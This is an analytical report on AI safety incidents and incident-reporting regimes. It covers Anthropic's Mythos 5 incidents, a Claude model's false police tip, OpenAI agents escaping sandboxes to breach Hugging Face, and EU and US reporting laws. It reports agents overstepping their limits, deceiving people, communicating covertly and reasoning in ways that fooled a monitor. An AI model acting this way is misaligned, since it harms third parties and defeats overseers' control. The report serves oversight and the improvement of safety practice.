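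Anthropic did not find a root cause for the second hazard, but it found a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that had a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The other version was trained without these tasks and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Staff found this version more usable, and Anthropic chose it but now calls that decision a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it trusted users' approval over a vague warning from testers.

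A later experiment supports the new training requirement. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, fell from 6 to 2. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen scored 4. The test used only 12 scenarios, but a control can be worth adopting before anyone has established the cause.

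The investigation also found that one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, was a weak control. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The log should therefore include a requirement that monitors judge actions both with and without the model's explanation.

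### A higher estimate or a new hazard?

Anthropic says that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. The documents it publishes with its models had described milder cases of both faults. That suggests re-estimating the existing risk rather than adding a new entry to the hazard analysis, which on the whole seems right. Keeping one entry preserves the earlier warnings, whereas a new entry would make the failure look unforeseen. But raising the severity rating isn't enough, because Anthropic's release tests gave no warning of the incidents. The entry also needs new controls.

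Two findings should have their own entries because the existing controls do less against them, which is also why the allergy device needed a separate entry for false statements. The first is a model deceiving people outside its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty", which goes beyond recklessness. The second is reasoning that misleads a monitor, which weakens a control that many other entries rely on.

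The label also determines which safety argument Anthropic has to re-examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. If the incidents count as known misalignment, they bear mainly on the first claim. But Anthropic did not know how severe the known faults could become, so it should re-examine the second claim too.

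### The false police tip

The September search looked for cases as severe as the four incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones, including some in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic said that these had minimal impact and that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence is close to the September hazard, so these cases add to the evidence of how often that hazard occurs.

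In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibited actions will nearly always have gaps, so a list of permitted actions would be safer for tests on live websites.

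The model sent the tip on 18 July, and police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The incident was a near miss because the tip website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from being forwarded. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The July search could not have shortened the delay, because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

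### METR's reviews

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

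The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If they are right, the low rating depends on an assumption that becomes weaker with each more capable model. The hazard log should state that assumption and require a new estimate before each such model goes into use.

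METR is investigating the four incidents separately. Its agreement with Anthropic, which initially ran for eight weeks from September, lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question staff about confidential matters. METR appeared not to have published any results by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a different project, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding of biased reasoning still rests mainly on Anthropic's study of its own models, with partial support from AISI's replays, so the log should record it as provisional.

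## The warning signs before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old records, whereas some OpenAI staff had seen agents break the limits of their test environment about six weeks before the breach. An alert in June and an outage in July were further signs of the same problem. OpenAI repaired what had visibly failed and restarted its tests, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

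OpenAI gave its account in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report, both published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's response, so OpenAI is almost the only source on what its staff knew.

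### Who knew what, and when

The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended most of the agents to have no contact with one another or the internet. But they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they began using that service to exchange messages. The breach happened during tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses.

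| Date and signal | Who knew | How they classified it | What they did | What a hazard review would have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's accounts show | – | Nothing | Are the agents really isolated from one another? |
| Late May: an agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet | An internal team | Not disclosed | No action disclosed | Which control failed, and which other runs depend on it? |
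| 27 June: a security tool flags agents scanning the network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | Not disclosed; not serious enough to stop the test | Let the test continue | Did the test permit this? If not, why is it still running? |
| 4–6 July: the shared service fails, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | Security responders and their leaders | A security incident | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked known routes, rebuilt it | Why did the agents do this, and has anyone seen it before? |
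| 7 July: cybersecurity tests restart | OpenAI does not name who approved it | Apparently a repaired fault | Resumed testing | What evidence shows that the agents will now stay isolated? |
| 19 July: a security tool flags unusual use of credentials | Security responders | Unexpected model behaviour, not yet linked to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | What have these agents reached outside the company? |
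| 20–21 July: OpenAI makes the link, tells Hugging Face and goes public | Executives, then everyone | Mainly a security issue | Shut down the tests and investigated | Does the log list the models' own behaviour as a cause? |

The breach ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to discover its part in it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI realised it was involved on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacting the company about them. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

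The July outage is the clearest example of information not reaching the people who needed it. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, and at least two groups inside OpenAI had already seen it. Yet OpenAI says that eight days later, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage.

Separate teams can each make a defensible decision and still get the overall answer wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a serious breach is coming, and that each of three signals is three times as likely to appear if a breach is coming as if it isn't. One signal raises the chance to about 3%. All three raise it to 21%, if they are independent. A team that would stop a test at 10% would continue after seeing any one signal, but would stop if it knew about all three. Signals from the same agents overlap, so the true figure would be lower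 than 21%. A shared hazard log would let staff assess the signals together.

On 28 May, two days after agents first used the service to reach the internet, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers incident response. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a plan that already included a way for employees to escalate concerns. The accounts of the incident do not report whether anyone used it in May or June.

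### Why the July repair left the hazard in place

On 5 and 6 July, the security team addressed a weakness that had given agents control of the shared service. The team removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the weakness to the software's developer. This work was competent, and that particular route stayed closed, but agents reached the internet another way just after midnight on 8 July. By that afternoon, they had a new message board in a different part of the same service.

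Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI executives, describes the July action as an only partly successful attempt to stop the messages. According to OpenAI's later post, clearing the message board was a side effect of the rebuild. If so, nobody had designed a control against the messages.

A log entry for "software weakness gives agents administrator access" could reasonably have closed on 6 July, but an entry for "agents under test communicate or reach the internet without permission" would have had to stay open because most of its causes remained. The service was still shared and connected to the outside, and the tests still contained tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, a research model never meant for release, during the weeks when the first message board was running, and rebuilding the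 service erased the messages but not what the model had learned.

The technical report's timeline also lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Each failure showed that a control had worked, but together they suggested that something was still trying to get out. A count of attempts as well as successes would have been useful to whoever approved the restart.

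A small trial could also have helped. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 joined the main message board. If that was 4% of them, a trial of 75 agents would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that would join. This estimate is too high because joining a busy board is easier than starting one. The trial would have revealed more if it had used the hardest tasks and given the agents plenty of time.

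### A security incident or a misaligned model

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, but treating the breach as a security issue leads to different follow-up work than treating it as a misalignment issue.

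Security staff normally find out how an intruder got in, close that route and replace the stolen credentials. This makes sense when the intruder is outside and has to start again, but here the intruder was an agent that OpenAI itself kept launching, with the same weights and the same tasks, thousands of times. The alert of 27 June was also ambiguous, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, and scanning a network could easily pass for part of the test.

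An alignment researcher would be more likely to ask why the model tried to leave its sandbox, but might also underestimate the urgency. Models often find unintended ways to score well, which is called reward hacking, and developers usually respond by correcting the training tasks. Someone who classifies an escape as reward hacking may plan to fix it in the next training run and let the current one continue. OpenAI has not published its staff's reasoning, so it is unclear whether either way of thinking explains the decisions in May and June. OpenAI does concede in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories.

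The log needs both readings and an owner for each. Under the nuclear industry's precursor method, for example, losing control of the shared service would have counted as a failed barrier even though no outsider had yet been harmed.

### How much was foreseeable

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says, correctly, that they "should" have. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document. An earlier response might only have delayed the breach, as the July repair did.

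Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. The first message was a polite request for a file. OpenAI has not disclosed how many other alerts its staff investigated and correctly dismissed that spring, so outsiders cannot tell how much the important ones stood out. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, titled her personal essay on the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It would be unfair to expect on-call staff to have predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

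The agents had orders to work alone and offline, and by late May an internal OpenAI team knew that some were doing neither. That was enough reason to reopen a hazard analysis, whether or not anyone predicted the incident.

Stopping would also have set OpenAI back very little. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, 36 days after the company disclosed the breach. Even if pausing one test for a day had been as harmful to OpenAI as delaying that run by a day, which seems a far too high estimate, the pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of such an incident was above 1 in 36. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend, because by then the tests had already stopped and staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system.

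### Unsolved tasks and missing monitors

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had more time to reason also joined more often. Before July, OpenAI could have found the unsolved tasks in its own test results and either removed them or given agents a permitted way to report that a task looked impossible.

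Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, which is more than the share that no model had solved. This is probably because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so models could get some answers in other ways.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check on their method. OpenAI's blog post confirms that its scorer contained no such check, but the agents did not know this, and they gained nothing from the attack. The difference in motive matters for choosing controls, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive to fool a check.

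OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. The immediate problem was therefore incomplete monitoring coverage, which is easier to fix than a lack of technology.

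The claim still deserves caution. OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, and if the current monitors include those improvements, they were built with knowledge of the incident they are being judged on. OpenAI has also not published a false-alarm rate. An alert is only useful if someone acts on it, and the responders of 27 June did not.

OpenAI also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Testers deliberately switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. But a model can be told to stay within bounds and still attempt its task, so there was little reason to leave that instruction out.

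### The new requirements

| Requirement | What OpenAI has announced | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by capability | For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, they must cover every other use with tools as well | The published rule, but not the share of runs covered |
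| Escalation | Severity levels will decide which teams must respond. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the worst alerts page them at any hour | Very little until OpenAI publishes the levels |
| Pause | After a severe alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is false | Nothing without alert records or drills |
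| Stopping and restarting | Clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its return | The accounts name no roles and no evidence needed for a restart |

The pause rule is the best of these because responders would need a reason to continue the test, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on 27 June.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents were reading secrets from OpenAI's own systems by 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before agents were reading the secrets, provided that the alert counted as severe and staff could tell which tests to stop. But half an hour can be too long. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data. The monitors therefore have to catch earlier steps, such as the first unauthorised message.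 OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

Some requirements have become stricter since August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. This is safer than a rule based on capability, which depends on someone measuring a new model's abilities in time. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Deciding to give that instruction now takes longer than carrying it out.

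OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. A useful minimum for restarting a stopped run would be a written statement of which hazard caused the stop, what has changed, and what test showed that the change works.

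*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so OpenAI will face pressure to cut the monitoring back once attention to the incident fades. OpenAI could make such cuts harder by publishing how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause and how long each decision takes. Outsiders could also run unannounced drills, though a few successes would be weak evidence that the monitoring works reliably.

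### What critics find missing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report omits the prompt OpenAI gave its agents and examples of their messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of the employees'. The blog post and the outside report quote the agents, which fills part of the gap. Nothing published so far explains why the team in May did not raise a wider alarm or why the responders in June let the test continue, which are the most important missing facts for anyone trying to improve an escalation procedure.

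OpenAI limited the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions.

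The report contains many details that embarrass OpenAI, including the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, therefore goes too far in arguing that these terms mean nobody should call the report independent. The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the redactions. An air-crash investigator would have interviewed the people on call and read what they wrote at the time.

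METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case the missing records may come out through the courts or state governments instead. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. (Whether the law required OpenAI to report the earlier signals is a separate question.)

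## Reporting incidents from deployers to model developers

California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach or the warning signs before it. But OpenAI did control the agents, the test environment and the logs. When a model fails inside another company's product, the people who see the harm usually work for a different company from the people who could explain it. European law will eventually require these companies to inform each other, but lawmakers have postponed most of these duties.

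### What each company can see

In an invented example, a bank in the EU uses an assistant that estimates whether customers can afford a loan and suggests what they should do. A software company built the assistant on a large AI developer's general-purpose model, which the developer then updates. When a payslip lists maternity pay under a certain abbreviation, the new version often treats the customer as having no income. The assistant tells her that she cannot refinance her debts and suggests an expensive short-term loan.

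| Question | Bank | Software company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the customer earn, and what did the advice cost her? | Knows | Does not know | Does not know |
| What text reached the model? | Sees only the conversation | Knows | Knows only while it keeps the records |
| When did the model change, and how? | May not know | Probably knows the date | Knows |
| Do other banks have the same problem? | Does not know | Knows only about its own clients | Could find out if they all reported |

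One bank's cases may be too few to reveal the problem. Suppose the update raises the rate of harmful advice from 1 to 3 in 100,000 conversations, and 50 banks each have 20,000 conversations a month. In the first month, 55% of the banks would see no case, and only 12% would see more than one. Across all the banks, the developer could expect 30 cases instead of 10, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. But if only 1 case in 10 were reported to the developer, it could expect three reports instead of one, and it would get three or more by chance 8% of the time even without the update.

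Even 1 in 10 may be too high. Suppose one affected customer in five complains, the bank's staff attribute half of those complaints to the assistant, the bank reports half of those to the software company, and the software company passes half of those on to the developer. The developer then hears about 1 case in 40. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred.

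### Records that nobody keeps

By the time a report arrives, the developer may have no records to check it against. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, and normally stored nothing for them. A bank has good reasons to want this, but the bank or the software company must then keep the records an investigator will need. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for riskier uses, including help with financial decisions.

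Privacy law may also prevent the bank from sending customers' details to the developer. The bank can often send details of a made-up customer with the same kind of payslip instead, after checking that the assistant makes the same mistake.

If the software company had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer would receive no data. This fault might be easier to trace, because the model would change only when the software company changed it. But the developer would not know who else was using the faulty version and could not correct their copies. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

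### The bank's case under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. The loan assistant qualifies because it assesses what customers can afford, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. A bank's ordinary chatbot does not qualify, even if it gives bad advice.

The software company is the system's "provider". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* defines a provider as a company that develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the bank put its own name on the assistant, it could become the provider and take on those duties.

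| Article | Duty in this case | Practical effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | The bank monitors the assistant and suspends it if it presents a risk. It tells the software company about a serious incident immediately, then the authorities | None until 2 December 2027 |
| 25 | The software company and the model developer agree in writing what information and technical help the developer will provide | None until 2 December 2027 |
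| 72 | The software company collects and analyses data on the assistant's performance throughout its life | None until 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | The software company reports serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases | None until 2 December 2027 |
| 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable models, reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |

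*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 25 and 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, which formally took effect in August 2026. However, Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, as the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. For AI in products such as medical devices, those rules start to apply on 2 August 2028.

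The model developer is the only company in the example whose duty to report under the Act is currently in force, and it is the least likely to know about the harm.

The gap may last longer for an assistant that is already in use. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that reached the market before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a supplier's model update would count as a significant change. It should, at least when it changes the advice customers get, because otherwise a company could replace the most important part of an old system without taking on any of the new duties.

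The bank's case also has to count as a serious incident. *Recital 155*, published by the European Commission, lists death, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Bad advice to women on maternity leave probably qualifies because it may amount to unlawful discrimination. The case for reporting would be weaker if the same advice went to customers at random, even though they could lose as much money. A provider that already reports under equivalent EU rules, as a bank might, has to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

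### Deadlines that add up

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for model developers' initial reports:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights

Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

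These deadlines start when a company learns of the incident, so delays accumulate along the supply chain. Suppose the bank launches its assistant in January 2028, when all the duties apply, and the model changes on 1 March. The bank connects a complaint with the assistant on 5 April and immediately tells the software company. The software company investigates, then reports to the authority and tells the developer on 20 April. The developer reports to the AI Office on 5 May. Everyone has met their deadlines, but more than nine weeks have passed since the update. If the developer keeps records for 30 days, then by the time it learns of the incident on 20 April, it has deleted all records from before the update and from the 20 days after it.

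The software company could avoid much of this delay by forwarding the bank's report on the day it arrives. Article 73 requires a report to the authorities once it is reasonably likely that the system caused the incident, but a supplier agreement under Article 25 could set a lower threshold for telling the developer. The agreement could also require the developer to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available for comparison. The Omnibus adds fines for companies that break the rule on supplier agreements, which should make large developers more willing to sign them.

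### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws discussed here focus on developers. None requires a deployer such as the bank to report anything, though California accepts reports from the public.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
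| What | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | "Critical safety incidents" |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The New York entries follow The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's 24-hour rule, under which the developer must tell law enforcement or another public authority, comes from the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could check whether a company has reported everything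 it should.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* explains that lawmakers had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and the EU Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that applies even if nobody is injured.

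California's deadline was therefore irrelevant. New York's 72-hour deadline would be too if the state's definition of an incident excludes such a breach. An early version of New York's bill covered incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm, but lawmakers later brought it closer to California's law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

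The EU's broader definition would probably not have led OpenAI to report the earlier signals. Agents exchanged messages in May and scanned OpenAI's own network in June, but they had not yet caused serious harm, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

### Whether a report changes the hazard analysis

A company can file an incident report on time without updating its hazard log. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the aims of reporting. Under Recital 155 of the AI Act, providers should also use experience from the field to improve their systems. The Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, assess the risk, take corrective action, and use monitoring data in their risk management. From December 2027, the software company should therefore record the bank's case in its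 hazard log.

A deployer's incident report may not lead the model developer to update its hazard analysis. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses, even with a similar model, are reasons for a developer to revisit the report in which it justifies a model's risks. This is probably the Code's most useful provision for keeping a hazard analysis up to date. But that report deals with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so a mistake about maternity pay could lead to a filing with the AI Office and no change to the developer's analysis.

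In California, an incident report can easily go no further than the state government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, but this may be too general for engineers to use. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers either.

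Developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities that affect national security or public safety. The bank's case fits none of these categories. It is also unclear how members use the agreement.

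### Nine older reporting systems

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems seldom combine learning with punishment successfully, because people who fear a fine report less. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which mostly collect cases of severe harm. Voluntary systems are better suited to near misses and are often run by an agency that cannot issue fines.

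A voluntary reporting system that works in one industry may not work in another. Pilots have sent more than two million reports to NASA's confidential scheme, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA. AI developers could behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details.

The definition of a reportable incident also matters. Some American states exempted companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California's requirement of physical harm could similarly let companies leave hacking by AI agents unreported.

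Pesticides may be the closest parallel to the bank's case, because the harm appears far from the manufacturer and nobody sees all of it. American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others. An AI equivalent would accept reports from customers, banks and software companies, then match those that involve the same model. (Wei and Heim did not weigh the benefits of such a system against its costs.)

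### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column shows what each might have changed in the cases so far.

| Recommendation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the June alert |
| Include training, testing and internal use | California would have heard about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's intrusions |
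| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Investigators could have examined how OpenAI's staff responded, as well as what its agents did |
| Make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent | Hugging Face might have learned sooner who had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The bank's developer might still have records from before the update |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Company lawyers would have less reason to advise delay |
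| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could test their own models for the same fault |

The last recommendation matters most for hazard analysis, because the other six could all succeed without anyone updating a log. Requiring near-miss reports would probably bring in the most new information, but regulators would need to define "near miss" precisely. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent contacted a system that its instructions put off limits, but a definition like "an event that could have caused harm" might cover much of what happens in a test of hacking skills.

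These proposals mainly concern frontier developers, so they would help with the bank's problem only indirectly. A bank would still need a reason to report incidents and somewhere to report them.

### Disclosing flaws before they cause harm

If the bank discovers the payslip fault in a routine test before any customer sees it, the bank has a flaw to report but no incident. Software companies already handle security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the maker, who gets a fixed period to repair the flaw before either publishes it.

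*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for AI developers to adopt this practice and extend it beyond security. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared channel that passes each report to every company affected. The shared channel is particularly useful for AI because the same input can make several companies' models fail. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to settle disputes about whether something is a flaw.

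Disclosing a flaw is less straightforward for models than for ordinary software, because retraining may only reduce the flaw and can add others. Whoever finds a flaw therefore needs to report how often it appears, and the developer needs to say how far they have reduced it. While working on the flaw, the developer could warn deployers privately, because deployers can respond to it even if they cannot repair the model. A bank, for example, can send affected customers to a human adviser.

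### Reporting beyond frontier models

The loan assistant could run on a small model instead of a frontier model, misread the same payslip and do the same damage, but the three state laws do not cover developers of small models. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power suit agents poorly, and that regulators should consider how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where people use it. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

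This is a strong argument for basing reporting requirements on the use as well as the model. Doing so would bring in far more companies. Matias and Zhang put the number of agent tools at hundreds of thousands by early 2026, and no office could investigate an incident from each. A sensible start would be to require reports for uses such as credit, healthcare and control of infrastructure, and let others report voluntarily.

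Matias and Zhang also warn that training may give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them. That is another reason for the bank to report what the system received and did, not just the model's own explanation.

### Objections and replies

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare may be up to 300 times as common as harm. At that ratio, an office that now receives 10 reports of harm a year could also receive 3,000 reports of near misses, or about 12 every working day. It could screen that many quickly, as the NRC's precursor programme shows, but could not fully investigate each one. The office could group reports by model version and type of fault, and investigate a group when it grows quickly or includes a case that could have killed someone.

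**Liability.** A company may not report an incident if it fears that the report will become evidence in a lawsuit. In one survey of doctors, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours that would shield companies from liability for taking part in reporting. The protection should be narrow. For example, a court could exclude the report itself but still let an injured customer obtain the original logs and sue over the harm. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, so any protection should come with a duty to preserve them.

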